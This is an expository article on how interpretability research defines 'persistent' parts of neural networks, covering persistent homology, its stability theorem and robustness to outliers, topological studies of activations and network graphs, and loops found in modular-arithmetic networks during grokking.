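# Persistent subsystems in neural representations: how persistence is defined and what it selects

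## What it means for part of a representation to persist

Interpretability research tries to explain a trained neural network's outputs by what happens inside it. Researchers often divide the network, or the numbers it computes, into parts small enough to study, such as a cluster of internal states, a direction, or a group of connections. Every method of division has settings that the researcher chooses, and a part that appears under one setting may disappear under another. To guard against this, researchers commonly vary the settings and keep the parts that reappear.

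"Persistent subsystem" is a convenient name rather than an established term, and usage varies. Gebhart, Schrater and Hylton (2019), in *Characterizing the Shape of Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks*, write about "persistent subgraphs". Researchers studying other kinds of part write about stable features or robust circuits, and they use these phrases for quite different tests. A definition broad enough to cover them all is that a persistent subsystem is a part of a network, or of its representations, that a researcher can identify as the same part across a stated family of changes. A part that appears under few of those changes, or only over a narrow range of them, is transient.

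### Activations, dictionaries and circuits

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called its activations, and passes them on. If the layer has $d$ units, the list is a point in a $d$-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space. Recording the same layer for many inputs gives a cloud of points. Activations are easy to record. *HOLE* (Athreya and Rosen, 2025), a tool for visualising how classifiers group their inputs, records them with "forward hooks", small functions that run whenever a chosen layer runs and copy its output without altering the network.

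Studies differ in what each point represents. Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, feed a fixed set of 750 prompts to a language model and keep the internal state at each prompt's last token (a token is a word or piece of a word), so each point represents a prompt. *TIPS* (2026) uses a single question and represents each of its tokens as a point. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026), each point is an attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, represented by its table of attention weights. The same software can find loops among prompts, tokens or heads, but a loop would mean something different about the model in each case.

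Two other kinds of part need a word. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i a_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $b$ a constant offset, $d_i$ the $i$-th direction in the dictionary and $a_i(x)$ its coefficient, which is zero for most $i$ on any one input. Each dictionary entry is an SAE feature. (Topologists use "feature" in an unrelated sense, for a connected piece, a loop or a void in a cloud of points.) A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers credit with one behaviour. To find one, they usually disable or replace components while the network runs on a chosen dataset, then keep the components whose effect exceeds a cut-off.

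A problem with all these methods is that they return an answer whatever the input. A clustering algorithm set to find eight clusters will divide even featureless data into eight. An SAE has as many dictionary entries as its designer gave it, and a circuit contains whatever passed the cut-off. Mapper is a clear example. It sorts data points into overlapping intervals by the value of a chosen function, clusters the points in each interval, and links clusters that share points. Chazal and Michel (2017), in *An introduction to Topological Data Analysis*, warn that small changes in the width and overlap of the intervals can change the resulting graph drastically, and that users commonly try a range of settings and keep the output they find most informative. Choosing output this way risks mistaking an artefact for structure in the data. Athreya and Rosen name two tools, TopoAct and TopoBERT, that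 apply Mapper to neural network activations.

Gebhart and colleagues raise a related objection to choosing one activation threshold and studying the subnetwork above it. They argue that activation values span a wide range, and that the information that decides the output may lie in many weak connections whose combined effect is large. A high threshold would discard these connections, and a low one would keep nearly everything.

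### Four choices behind every definition

A definition of persistence has to specify what kind of part is at issue, what to vary, when a part found under one condition counts as the same part under another (the matching rule), and how to score survival.

Varying a scale or threshold is a different exercise from resampling, although both go by the name of persistence. When a researcher raises a distance threshold, the data and the network stay fixed, and everything linked at the lower threshold remains linked at the higher one. The stages nest inside each other, so matching comes free: a cluster at scale 2 sits inside exactly one cluster at scale 5. (Where links can also disappear, as they do between one layer and the next, the nesting fails, and zigzag persistence extends the method to such sequences.)

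Resampling means redrawing something that could have come out differently, and the results are not nested inside one another. Two SAEs trained from different random seeds list their entries in unrelated orders, and hardly any direction in one will exactly equal a direction in the other. The researcher must therefore choose how close two directions have to be to count as a match. This cut-off is an additional setting, and the number of "persistent" parts depends on it.

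It also matters a great deal what the researcher draws afresh:

- With new data, the network stays the same and only the inputs change. A part that disappears belonged to the sample.
- With a new seed, something gets trained again from other random starting values. If that is the network, survival suggests that the part belongs to the task or the architecture and not to one training run. If only the SAE is trained again, on the same network, survival says something about the SAE's reliability and nothing about other networks.
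- With single variables, the researcher redraws one variable at a time given the rest, and asks what information about the whole system survives. Neither the dataset nor the training run has to change.

The score is usually either a lifetime, the range of scales over which a part exists, or a reappearance rate, the share of resamples in which a match is found. The reappearance probability of SAE features is an example of the second. The two scores can give very different results. A single point far from an otherwise compact cloud has a long lifetime because it stays separate over a long range of scales, but a random half of the data misses it half the time. A small, densely sampled ring has a short lifetime because it is small, but nearly every random half of the data contains it.

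Malhotra and colleagues varied the distance scale, the data and the seed in one study, which makes it a useful test of this vocabulary. They fine-tuned four language models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on examples of helpful and harmless replies, saved the models at intervals, and measured the shape of each saved model's activation cloud across all distance scales. They repeated the measurement on 64 subsamples of the prompts for each condition, and reran the fine-tuning with three seeds for three of the models. The shape of the cloud changed fastest early in fine-tuning and then settled, and this pattern recurred across seeds. But they compared only summaries and rates of change between seeds, and did not follow individual loops or clusters from one seed to another. The study therefore shows that a pattern in training persisted, but testing whether any part of the model persisted would have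 required a rule for matching parts.

### Persistent homology step by step

Persistent homology is the most developed way of varying a scale. It starts from a finite cloud of points and a distance between them. At a given scale $\varepsilon$, every two points whose distance is at most $\varepsilon$ are linked. Every three points that are all linked to each other form a filled triangle, every four form a filled tetrahedron, and so on in higher dimensions. The result is the Vietoris–Rips complex at scale $\varepsilon$. As $\varepsilon$ grows from zero, links and filled shapes are added but never removed, so the complexes form a nested sequence, called a filtration. Because there are finitely many points, the complex changes at only finitely many scales, each equal to the distance between some pair of points.

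The simplest feature to track is the number of connected pieces, which topologists call zero-dimensional homology, or $H_0$. For example, five points might lie on a line at 0, 1, 3, 10 and 11.5.

| Scale | What happens | Pieces afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | every point stands alone | 5 |
| 1 | 0 and 1 join | 4 |
| 1.5 | 10 and 11.5 join | 3 |
| 2 | 3 joins the piece containing 0 and 1 | 2 |
| 7 | the two remaining pieces join | 1 |

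Each piece has a birth, the scale at which it appears, and a death, the scale at which it merges into another. All five pieces are born at 0. Four of them die, at 1, 1.5, 2 and 7, and one never does. A barcode shows each piece as a horizontal bar from birth to death, so the bars here have lengths 1, 1.5, 2, 7 and infinity. The number of clusters at any scale is the number of bars that cross it, which is two at scale 5. "Two clusters" is the persistent description of these data because it holds from 2 to 7, while "three clusters" holds only from 1.5 to 2.

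When two pieces merge, the usual rule, given by Chazal and Michel, is that the more recent one dies. This works in a filtration where pieces are born at different levels, but it can't choose between the pieces in the example above because they are all the same age. The bar of length 7 belongs to the gap between the clusters, and calling it "the bar of the left cluster" would be arbitrary. A barcode alone therefore does not identify a part of the representation. Athreya and Rosen make a similar point about practice, noting that much earlier work on neural networks reduces barcodes to summary numbers and so loses the record of which data points made up which feature. HOLE keeps the membership of each cluster at each scale for that reason.

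One dimension up, $H_1$ counts loops. A loop is a closed chain of links that is not the rim of some filled triangles, and two closed chains count as the same loop if their difference is such a rim. In symbols, $H_1 = Z_1/B_1$, the closed chains modulo the rims. *GPU-Accelerated Computation of Vietoris-Rips Persistence Barcodes* (2020) gives the example of the four corners of a square with sides of length 1. At scale 1, the four sides enter and enclose an empty middle, so a loop is born. At scale $\sqrt{2}$, both diagonals enter, the triangles fill in, and the loop dies. Its lifetime is $\sqrt{2} - 1$, about 0.41.

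The lifetime of a loop, which is the length of its bar, depends on how densely the data sample a shape as well as on the shape itself. If four points are spaced evenly on a circle of radius 1, the loop lasts from a distance of 1.41 to 2, a lifetime of 0.59. With twelve points on the same circle, it lasts from 0.52, when neighbours join, to 1.73, when triangles large enough to span the middle appear. Its lifetime is then 1.21, about twice as long. Comparing lifetimes between clouds of different sizes is therefore risky. Differences in convention can also mislead, because some authors record the distance between points when a link enters, while others grow a ball around each point and record its radius, which is half that distance.

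A persistence diagram holds the same information as a barcode. It plots each bar as a point, with birth on the horizontal axis and death on the vertical axis. Long bars lie far above the diagonal where birth equals death, and short ones lie near it. Most users follow the rule of thumb that features lasting across many scales are genuine structure and short-lived ones are noise. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* states this rule as fact. Chazal and Michel more cautiously write that longer bars are "intuitively" more relevant and that analysts generally treat points near the diagonal as noise.

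### The stability theorem

*Stability of Persistence Diagrams* (Cohen-Steiner, Edelsbrunner and Harer, 2007) proves that small changes in the input cause only small changes in the diagram. This theorem is the best argument for the rule of thumb. Stating it requires a distance between diagrams.

Pair every point of one diagram with a point of the other. The diagrams will usually have different numbers of points, so let any point pair with a spot on the diagonal instead, which amounts to treating it as a bar of length zero. The cost of a pairing is the largest shift, in birth or in death, that any pair requires. The bottleneck distance $d_B$ is the lowest cost that any pairing can achieve:

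$$d_B(D, D') = \inf_{\gamma}\ \sup_{p \in D} \|p - \gamma(p)\|_\infty$$

where $\gamma$ ranges over the pairings and $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the larger of the two coordinate differences.

The theorem concerns continuous functions $f$ and $g$ on the same space. (It needs mild conditions: the space can be cut into finitely many triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and the homology stays finite and changes at finitely many levels.) For each function, the filtration consists of the regions where its value is at most $t$, as $t$ rises. Then

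$$d_B(D(f), D(g)) \le \sup_x |f(x) - g(x)|.$$

For a cloud of data points, let $f(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest point in the cloud. The region where $f$ is at most $t$ is the union of balls of radius $t$ around the points. The largest difference between the functions for two clouds equals the Hausdorff distance between the clouds, which is the smallest $\delta$ such that every point in each cloud is within $\delta$ of a point in the other.

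The Vietoris–Rips version has a factor of two because a link's length can change by $2\delta$ if both its ends can move by $\delta$. Any link present at scale $t$ in one cloud is therefore present by scale $t + 2\delta$ in the other, and the diagrams differ by at most $2\delta$. In *Persistence stability for geometric complexes*, Chazal, de Silva and Oudot (2012) extended this bound from finite clouds to a much larger class of spaces, using a version of the Hausdorff distance that compares shapes regardless of their position.

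If two diagrams are at bottleneck distance at most $d$, every bar longer than $2d$ in one is matched to a bar in the other, not to a point on the diagonal. To see why, suppose such a bar runs from $b$ to $e$ and is matched to a diagonal point $(m, m)$. Then $b$ and $e$ both lie within $d$ of $m$, and hence within $2d$ of each other, which contradicts the bar's length. The matching bar's birth is within $d$ of $b$ and its death is within $d$ of $e$, so its length is at least $e - b - 2d$.

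Together, the two results imply that if no point moves by more than $\delta$, then $d = 2\delta$, and every bar longer than $4\delta$ has a partner. The loop in the twelve points on the circle has a lifetime of 1.21, so each point can move by up to 0.30, nearly a third of the radius, without destroying the loop. For the four corners of the unit square, the limit is about 0.10.

That supports half of the rule of thumb, for one sort of disturbance. It doesn't support the other half, that short bars are noise, because a short bar can survive even when the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will. If each of the five points on the line moves by at most 0.4, the theorem guarantees survival only for bars longer than 1.6. But no gap between neighbours can change by more than 0.8, so even the bar of length 1 survives, with a length of at least 0.2.

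Cohen-Steiner, Edelsbrunner and Harer (2005, conference version) treat a feature's importance and its stability as nearly the same question, since one can measure importance by how much change it takes to remove the feature. A long bar is important by that definition. An interpretability researcher who calls a feature important usually means instead that the network's behaviour depends on it.

### What the theorem does not give

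First, points matched between two diagrams need not represent the same part. The theorem matches pairs of numbers, a birth and a death. Cohen-Steiner and colleagues point out that the locations where features are born and die are not stable. When two critical levels swap order, the point where a feature is born can pair with a different point of death, even though the diagram barely changes. They also note that two shapes with close diagrams need not resemble each other. Bars of similar length in two networks are therefore weak evidence that the networks share a structure.

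Outliers are a worse problem in practice. The Hausdorff distance depends on the worst-placed point, so one stray point can make it large and the bound useless. Adding a sixth point at 6.5 to the five on the line replaces the bar of length 7 with two bars of length 3.5. A point added at the centre of the twelve-point circle links to all twelve at scale 1 and fills the middle. The loop then lasts only from 0.52 to 1, and its lifetime drops from 1.21 to 0.48. *Robust Persistence Diagrams using Reproducing Kernels* (2020) shows the same effect on a noisy circle, where a few outliers sharply shorten the main loop's bar and create spurious loops. *A Robust Persistent Homology* (2025) also states that a single outlier can create false features or fill in real cavities.

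Chazal, Fasy and colleagues (2014) write in *Robust Topological Inference* that "even one outlier is deadly". This is consistent with the stability theorem. Vishwanath, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2022) state in *Robust Topological Inference in the Presence of Outliers* that persistent homology is stable when the Hausdorff distance is small, but highly sensitive to outliers, which make that distance large. Athreya and Rosen list robustness to noise among the method's advantages for studying activations, but this is true only when the noise shifts points slightly, even if it shifts many of them, and a large shift of a single point is enough to break it.

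One remedy for outliers is the distance to a measure, which Chazal, Fasy and colleagues study. It replaces the distance to the nearest data point with a root-mean-square distance to the $k$ nearest. A lone outlier then has little influence, because its neighbours are all far away. This method adds a setting, the fraction of the data that counts as "near". The theorem also contains no probabilities, so it can't be used to estimate how far a new sample of inputs is likely to fall from the first. Bootstrap tests of loops address that statistical question.

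The theorem also gives no evidence that the model uses the structure, because its only input is the cloud, which contains no information about what later layers do with it. If we add two units to a layer so that their joint values trace a wide circle as the inputs vary, and set all their outgoing weights to zero, the barcode will show a long-lived loop, but deleting the loop will not change any output. The bars can also change when the network's function does not. In a network whose units pass positive values unchanged and set negative ones to zero, we can multiply one unit's incoming weights and offset by 100 and divide its outgoing weights by 100 without changing the function the network computes. This stretches the activation cloud a hundredfold along one axis, which can change the bars. Lifetimes depend on the chosen distance, and there is no special reason to assume that ordinary Euclidean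 distance in activation space is the one relevant to the network's computation.

The fine-tuning study by Malhotra and colleagues shows how hard it is to settle the question by observation alone. In their three models without prior instruction training, the shape of the activation cloud changed considerably during fine-tuning, while the share of harmful prompts the models refused stayed near 2–3%. They take this as a sign that persistent homology detects changes that coarse measures of behaviour miss. A finer measure, the shift in the models' next-token probabilities, did show that the outputs were changing too. But it is equally possible that the change in shape had nothing to do with refusal. They tracked shape and behaviour without intervening on either, so their data can't separate the two readings.

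## Subnetworks and clusters that survive a change of threshold

Gebhart and colleagues used persistent homology to extract subnetworks from image classifiers. They kept the input fixed and followed the network through every activation threshold. This gives a separate set of subnetworks for each image.

### Building the graph

For a given image, every unit becomes a node, including the input pixels and the output units, and every connection becomes an edge. The edge from unit $u$ to unit $v$ has weight

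$$\phi(u,v) = |w_{u \to v}\, h_u|$$

where $w_{u \to v}$ is the connection weight and $h_u$ is the activation of $u$. This is the size of $u$'s contribution to the sum that $v$ receives. The absolute value puts strong suppression on a par with strong excitation, since either can affect the output. Gebhart and Schrater (2017), in *Adversary Detection in Neural Networks via Persistent Homology*, had made the same choice in an earlier study of one small network. Convolutional layers apply the same small filter at every position in an image, so Gebhart and colleagues write the operation out as a large sparse matrix, which gives each use of the filter its own edge.

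Edges then enter from strongest to weakest, along with the units they connect. An edge between two new units forms a new subgraph. When a later edge joins two subgraphs, the younger one dies. Unlike the clusters of points in the earlier example, these subgraphs form at different thresholds, so it is usually clear which is younger. Each lifetime therefore belongs to a definite set of units and edges.

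For example, suppose units a, c and e are in one layer, units b, d and f are in the next, and the five strongest edges are these:

| Edge | Weight | What happens | Subgraphs afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| a–b | 0.90 | a–b forms | ab |
| c–d | 0.80 | c–d forms | ab, cd |
| e–f | 0.35 | e–f forms | ab, cd, ef |
| d–e | 0.32 | e–f joins the older c–d and dies | ab, cdef |
| b–c | 0.30 | c–d joins the older a–b and dies | abcdef |

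The subgraph e–f lives for 0.35 − 0.32 = 0.03, and c–d lives for 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50. The oldest, a–b, never dies.

A single threshold of 0.5 would miss e–f. A threshold of 0.33 would show three subgraphs, but not that one of them had only just formed and was about to merge. At 0.31 there are two subgraphs, as at 0.5, but one has four units instead of two. You need the whole sequence of thresholds to see that a–b and c–d stay separate from 0.80 down to 0.30.

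The lifetimes depend on whether they are measured in steps or by weight. Gebhart and colleagues first define a lifetime as the number of steps between birth and death in the ordered list of edges, so e–f lasts one step and c–d lasts three. Measured by weight, c–d lasts about 17 times as long as e–f.

Measuring lifetime by weight also fits poorly with their reason for avoiding thresholds, which was that many weak connections may jointly decide the output. No edge weight is below zero, so a subgraph that forms at weight 0.35 and later merges can't have a lifetime above 0.35. Persistence records weak connections, but ranking by lifetime still tends to place them low.

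Edge weights also depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Rescaling one unit, as described earlier, leaves the network's function unchanged but makes every edge into that unit 100 times stronger. Those edges then enter the filtration sooner, so different subgraphs can persist.

### What the subgraphs predict

Gebhart and colleagues trained two small convolutional networks on each of two datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). Both had two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones. One used ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, and the other used sigmoid units, which map every value to between 0 and 1. A third network, a variant of the larger AlexNet, classified the small colour photographs of CIFAR10.

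They compared two images using what they call the lifetime-weighted distance. For each image, every edge that occurs in either image's subgraphs gets a value, which is its weight times the lifetime of the subgraph containing it, or zero if the edge is absent from that image's subgraphs. The distance compares the two images' values edge by edge. Both images pass through the same network, so an edge in one graph corresponds to the same connection in the other.

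They then trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier that can work from pairwise comparisons, to predict an image's class from its subgraphs alone. They also tested the classifier on adversarial inputs, images altered slightly so that the network misclassifies them. The original networks had 0% accuracy on these.

| Dataset and network | Subgraph classifier | Original network | True class recovered from adversarial inputs |
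|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ReLU | 89.3% | 97.6% | 70.3% |
| MNIST, sigmoid | 89.1% | 88.8% | 83.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ReLU | 89.3% | 90.0% | 80.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, sigmoid | 80.0% | 80.2% | 73.3% |

The subgraph classifier fell well short of the ReLU network on MNIST but came within one percentage point of the network in the other three cases, without any tuning. Gebhart and colleagues take this as evidence that the subgraphs are pathways carrying task-relevant information from input to output. They think the adversarial results suggest that information about the original class remains in the network's overall structure even when the output is wrong.

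The results do show that a classifier can decode the class from the subgraphs, but that is a weaker claim. The graph includes the input pixels, and if a black pixel has the value zero, its edges have weight zero. The list of edges therefore gives a rough picture of the digit, and a classifier might identify the class from that without using anything the network computed. This would also explain the adversarial results, because an adversarial image still looks much like the original. Gebhart and colleagues didn't train a comparable classifier on raw pixels, but they did find that images of the same class were less cohesive when compared by their subgraphs than when compared directly. That gives some reason to suspect that most of the class information in the subgraphs comes from the image.

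Even if the class information came from the hidden layers, the subgraphs might not cause the output. Suppose a unit receives contributions of +5 and −5 from two others. Both edges are strong and enter the filtration early, but deleting both would leave the unit's input unchanged. To test whether a long-lived subgraph matters, a researcher could delete it, rerun the network, and check whether the output changes more than it does after deleting equally many edges of similar strength elsewhere. Gebhart and colleagues report neither this test nor a comparison with plain thresholding, in which the same classifier would receive every edge above a fixed weight. Their experiments therefore don't show whether lifetimes contributed to the classifier's accuracy.

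Their analysis of how adversarial inputs work is also observational. Most adversarial images produced subgraphs with more edges than the originals did (100%, 89% and 80% on the three architectures). If an attack worked by activating the structure of the class it pushes the network towards, the added edges should also occur in the subgraphs of ordinary images from that class. They looked for this pattern in matrices of edge overlap and didn't find it. They conclude that attacks work by altering the original image's dominant structure, which is a reasonable reading of the overlaps, but nobody removed the added edges to see whether the correct prediction returned.

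### Comparisons on network graphs

Goibert, Ricatte and Dohmatob (2022), in *An Adversarial Robustness Perspective on the Topology of Neural Networks*, came closer to supplying the missing baseline. They built the same kind of graph but kept only the edges whose weights had grown least in magnitude during training. They hypothesized that clean inputs rely on a small set of well-trained "highway" edges, while adversarial inputs also use these less-trained edges. To tell clean from adversarial inputs, they trained one classifier on the graph's $H_0$ diagram and another on the raw weights of the same edges.

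The diagrams did better overall than raw weights across three attacks and four combinations of dataset and architecture. Raw weights performed about as well as two established detection methods only on the small networks. This is decent evidence that persistence can make information in a graph easier to use. The experiments don't compare persistence with thresholding by edge strength, however, because Goibert and colleagues selected edges by their training history. A diagram also doesn't record which edges it came from, so the detector's success doesn't identify a particular subnetwork. Goibert and colleagues call the neglected edges a source of vulnerability, but left the effect of removing them to future work.

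Other researchers have used network graphs mainly to monitor networks or to analyse their inputs. *Topological Uncertainty* (Lacombe, Ike and colleagues, 2021) computes a diagram for each layer and each input, and *Uncertainty of Network Topology with Applications to Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses diagrams from the same kind of graph to detect inputs unlike the training data. *Towards Interaction Detection Using Topological Analysis on Neural Networks* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2020) uses the weights of a trained network, not its activations, to find input variables that interact. It follows the usual rule of thumb that components lasting over a wide range of thresholds are more representative of the network's connectivity.

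### Neural persistence and the shuffling test

The best-studied measure in this family also ignores the input. Rieck, Togninalli and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Persistence*, take the absolute value of every weight, divide by the largest in the network, and add each layer's connections from strongest to weakest. All units are present from the start, with birth value 1, so the only events are mergers. The edges that cause mergers form the layer's maximum spanning tree, which is the set of edges that connects all the units without loops and has the greatest total weight. If $T$ is the set of weights in this tree, the layer's neural persistence is

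$$\mathrm{NP}_p = \Big(\sum_{w \in T} (1-w)^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

To score a network, Rieck and colleagues divide each layer's value by its theoretical maximum and average over layers.

The name is a little misleading, because a high score means that the connections holding a layer together are weak relative to the largest weight in the network. Suppose the five numbers in the earlier example were normalised weights, with every other connection between those units weaker than 0.30. The lifetimes would then be 0.10, 0.20, 0.65, 0.68 and 0.70, so the strongest connection would have the shortest bar. Also, because all the units appear at once, no bar belongs to a particular subgraph.

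Rieck and colleagues proposed the score as a measure of a network's structural complexity. They reported that it reflected the benefits of two common training techniques, dropout and batch normalisation. They also proposed a rule for when to stop training, based on the score's growth. The rule needs no validation data, and in their experiments it gave accuracy comparable to the usual method.

Girrbach, Christensen and colleagues (2023) tested whether the score depends on how the weights are arranged in *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence*. They trained networks with two to four layers of weights on three image datasets, shuffled the entries within each weight matrix, and recalculated the score. Shuffling keeps the same weights but destroys any pattern in how they connect units, so the score should change if it measures network structure.

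Shuffling changed the score considerably in linear classifiers, which have a single weight matrix. In the deeper networks, it had a detectable effect in 60 of 72 tests on the first layer and in none of the 144 tests on later layers. The changes in later layers were mostly below 0.02, about as large as the differences between training runs. Without relevant structure, the score roughly tracked the variance of the weights. Variance also worked about as well as the score when used as a stopping rule. With variance, training ran two epochs longer on average and test accuracy was slightly higher.

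This is a strong objection to neural persistence as a measure of structure in deep networks. It applies less directly to Gebhart and colleagues, whose graphs depend on the input and who tracked which edges belonged to which subgraph. But it shows that a topological score can be useful while carrying almost no information about topology. A good result on a practical task can't rule this out without a control such as shuffling.

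Girrbach and colleagues proposed a replacement, deep graph persistence, which considers the whole network at once. They first standardise the weights in each layer. Then, for every pair of an input unit and an output unit, they find the path whose weakest edge is as strong as possible:

$$S_{ab} = \max_{\text{paths } a \to b}\ \min_{\text{edges on path}} \text{weight}.$$

The score comes from the maximum spanning tree of these values. It no longer tracked weight variance, but it gave no practical advantage as a stopping rule.

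A version that includes activations was better at detecting corrupted images. With batches of 100 CIFAR-10 images, it detected randomly blackened pixels 79.9% of the time, against 58.8% for the method from *Topological Uncertainty*. It was worse than some baselines at detecting blur on the same dataset, and it did poorly on rotation and zoom. Much of its advantage may come from standardisation. When Girrbach and colleagues standardised the older method's layers and changed nothing else, its detection rate for Gaussian noise on MNIST rose from 37.2% to 75.1%. The full new method reached 79.2%.

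### Clusters of activations

HOLE, a tool by Athreya and Rosen, applies $H_0$ to a layer's activation cloud, which has one point per input, instead of to subgraphs of the network. They acknowledge that this is equivalent to single-linkage clustering, an old method that repeatedly merges the two clusters with the closest pair of points.

HOLE's default is cosine distance, $1 - \cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between two activation vectors. It ignores the vectors' lengths. Athreya and Rosen prefer it because they think learned representations carry meaning mainly through direction, and because Euclidean distances tend to become nearly equal in high dimensions. HOLE also supports Euclidean, Manhattan, Chebyshev and Mahalanobis distances, distances along a graph of nearest neighbours, and versions adjusted for local density. The reported experiments use cosine distance, so they don't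 show whether the same clusters would survive under another distance.

HOLE uses the true class labels, rather than the clusters' lifetimes, to choose the scale at which it draws clusters. It selects the scale that maximises 0.7 times purity plus 0.3 times homogeneity. Purity is the share of points whose label matches the majority label in their cluster. Homogeneity, as Athreya and Rosen use the term, is the share of points that lie in the cluster containing the most points of their class. The highlighted clusters are therefore the ones that best match the classes, whether or not they last over a long range of scales.

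The main experiment used a vision transformer, which classifies an image by processing it as a sequence of patches. The model classified CIFAR-10 test images with 96.0% accuracy, and the analysis used 200 of them, 20 from each class. Homogeneity was 0.05 in layer 0, 0.23 in layer 9, 0.77 in layer 10 and 0.87 in layer 11, the last layer. The number of clusters fell from 199 in layer 0 to 33 in layer 11. Purity was at least 0.95 in every layer, since a cluster containing one image is always pure.

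The rise in the last two layers is large and convincing. The numbers for the early layers are less informative because of how HOLE chooses the scale. Putting every image in its own cluster gives a purity of 1 and a homogeneity of 0.05, for a combined score of 0.715, while putting all the images in one cluster scores only 0.37. When classes don't separate well, the rule therefore favours giving nearly every image its own cluster. The 199 clusters in layer 0 show that no scale matched the labels much better than this, but they are weak evidence about the shape of the activations.

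Athreya and Rosen also checked whether the clusters depended on the choice of images. Over ten random draws of 200 images, they found 9 or 10 clusters in layer 11 each time, which they take to show that the structure belongs to the model. But they counted clusters after filtering out very small ones, and before filtering the count ranged from 18 to 52. It also rose with sample size in a separate test, from 23 clusters for 250 images to 464 for 2,000. The large clusters seem to reappear under new data, but the number of clusters reported depends on the filter as well as the model.

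Adding the strongest Gaussian noise tested to the images lowered accuracy from 95.8% to 68.3% and raised the number of clusters in layer 11 from 33 to 128. Purity hardly changed, but the average share of a class found in its largest cluster fell from 0.87 to 0.37, so the classes had broken into fragments instead of mixing with each other. Results from an image classifier (ResNet-50) and a language model that labels names in text (BERT) were mostly visual and showed the same broad pattern, with classes forming separate clusters in late layers.

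The compression experiments bear most directly on whether the clusters matter. Athreya and Rosen reduced the precision of the vision transformer's weights to 8 bits. Accuracy fell from 96.0% to 94.0%, while homogeneity fell from 0.71 to 0.61 in layer 10 and from 0.85 to 0.80 in layer 11. The drops in homogeneity aren't much larger than the variation between measurements of the uncompressed model, which scored 0.77 and 0.87 in the same layers in the first experiment. Both sets of figures are averages over three draws of images.

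In ResNet-50, the same compression visibly changed the cluster diagrams but left accuracy at exactly 89.5%. Athreya and Rosen interpret this as damage that does not show up in accuracy. But the unchanged accuracy is also some evidence that the classifier doesn't depend on the details that changed. Deciding between the two readings would require intervening on the clusters themselves, for instance by shifting one class's activations towards another's and measuring when the predictions change.

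## Loops in activation space: modular arithmetic and the days of the week

A long-lived loop ($H_1$) suggests that the network has arranged something in a cycle, which is a bolder interpretation than a cluster invites. This is easy to believe for modular arithmetic because the task itself is cyclic, but the days of the week are a harder case. Researchers found the days arranged in a ring inside language models, and some took this as evidence that the models represent time continuously around the week.

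### A loop where the task is cyclic

Modular addition works like a clock, on which five hours after 9 is 2. The network receives two whole numbers $a$ and $b$, each from 0 to $p-1$, and has to output the remainder when $a+b$ is divided by $p$. The number after $p-1$ is 0, so the numbers form a cycle by construction. Small networks trained on this task regularly arrange them that way. According to *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), many studies have found that the learned vector for the number $i$ is approximately

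$$e_i \approx r\,\big(\cos(2\pi i/p),\ \sin(2\pi i/p)\big),$$

which places the numbers in order around a circle of radius $r$.

Networks trained on modular addition often grok: they fit their training examples early, do badly on unseen examples for thousands of steps, and then rapidly reach near-perfect accuracy on them. In *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026) examined whether a loop appears when accuracy on unseen examples rises. They trained a two-layer transformer and a simpler feed-forward network (an MLP) with $p$ set to 113, 149 and 197. Each network trained on 20%, 25% or 30% of all possible pairs, with five seeds per setting. They saved the network every 500 steps, took the learned starting vector for each of the $p$ numbers, centred and normalised this cloud, and computed its Vietoris–Rips bars.

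In the transformer with $p = 197$, the longest $H_1$ bar stayed at about 0.08 while the network was memorising, then rose to between 0.20 and 0.25 as it began to generalise. The rise came around step 15,000 to 20,000 when the network trained on 30% of the pairs, and around step 35,000 to 45,000 when it trained on 20%, so it tracked the jump in accuracy rather than the length of training. The other two values of $p$ gave the same pattern. In the MLP the longest bar rose further, to about 0.29–0.35 in the starting vectors and 0.4–0.5 in the third hidden layer.

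These bars are still short for a clean circle. If the normalisation puts points at a distance of about 1 from the centre, 197 evenly spaced points on a circle would give a bar of about 1.7. The bars are probably shorter because the network uses several circles at once. When Tang and colleagues split the starting vectors into waves of different frequencies, a few frequencies came to dominate. A circle of frequency $f$ puts the number $i$ at angle $2\pi f i/p$, so different frequencies put different numbers next to each other. Combining them gives a closed curve that winds through several dimensions and can leave much smaller holes than a single circle would. Consistent with this, the combined length of all the $H_1$ bars rose from about 20 to between 30 and 50, and the longest bar can account for almost none of that increase.

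### Controls, timing and dimension

Tang and colleagues tested whether loops appear simply because training is long enough. They randomly permuted some training labels, which makes the arithmetic harder to learn but still lets the network memorise its examples. With up to 10% of labels permuted, the transformer still generalised, and the longest $H_1$ bar in the starting vectors had a rank correlation of about 0.7 to 0.8 with test accuracy. With 20% permuted, the transformer fitted its training data but didn't generalise within 60,000 steps, and the correlation fell to 0.08. Long training and low training error are therefore not enough to produce the pattern.

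They also trained networks on the MNIST digits, which have no obvious cyclic order. The longest bar grew slowly and noisily, and no dominant loop emerged. This is a weaker control because MNIST differs from modular addition in many ways besides lacking a cycle. For example, test accuracy rose gradually instead of jumping. An arithmetic task that produces grokking but has no cyclic structure would be a better comparison.

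In the transformer, test accuracy changed about 1,000 steps (two checkpoints) before the matching changes in topology, while in the MLP there was no lag. Tang and colleagues suggest that the transformer first learns a correct mapping from inputs to outputs and then reorganises its representation. If so, the visible loop is a result of the solution and can't be what first made it work. But the loop may also have been there earlier, hidden by variation in other dimensions. *Beyond Neural Collapse* notes that in modular-addition networks the last layer usually becomes organised before the starting vectors settle, which would also make a loop in the starting vectors lag behind accuracy. The transformer lag plots show total $H_0$ persistence, so they are only indirect evidence about when the loop formed.

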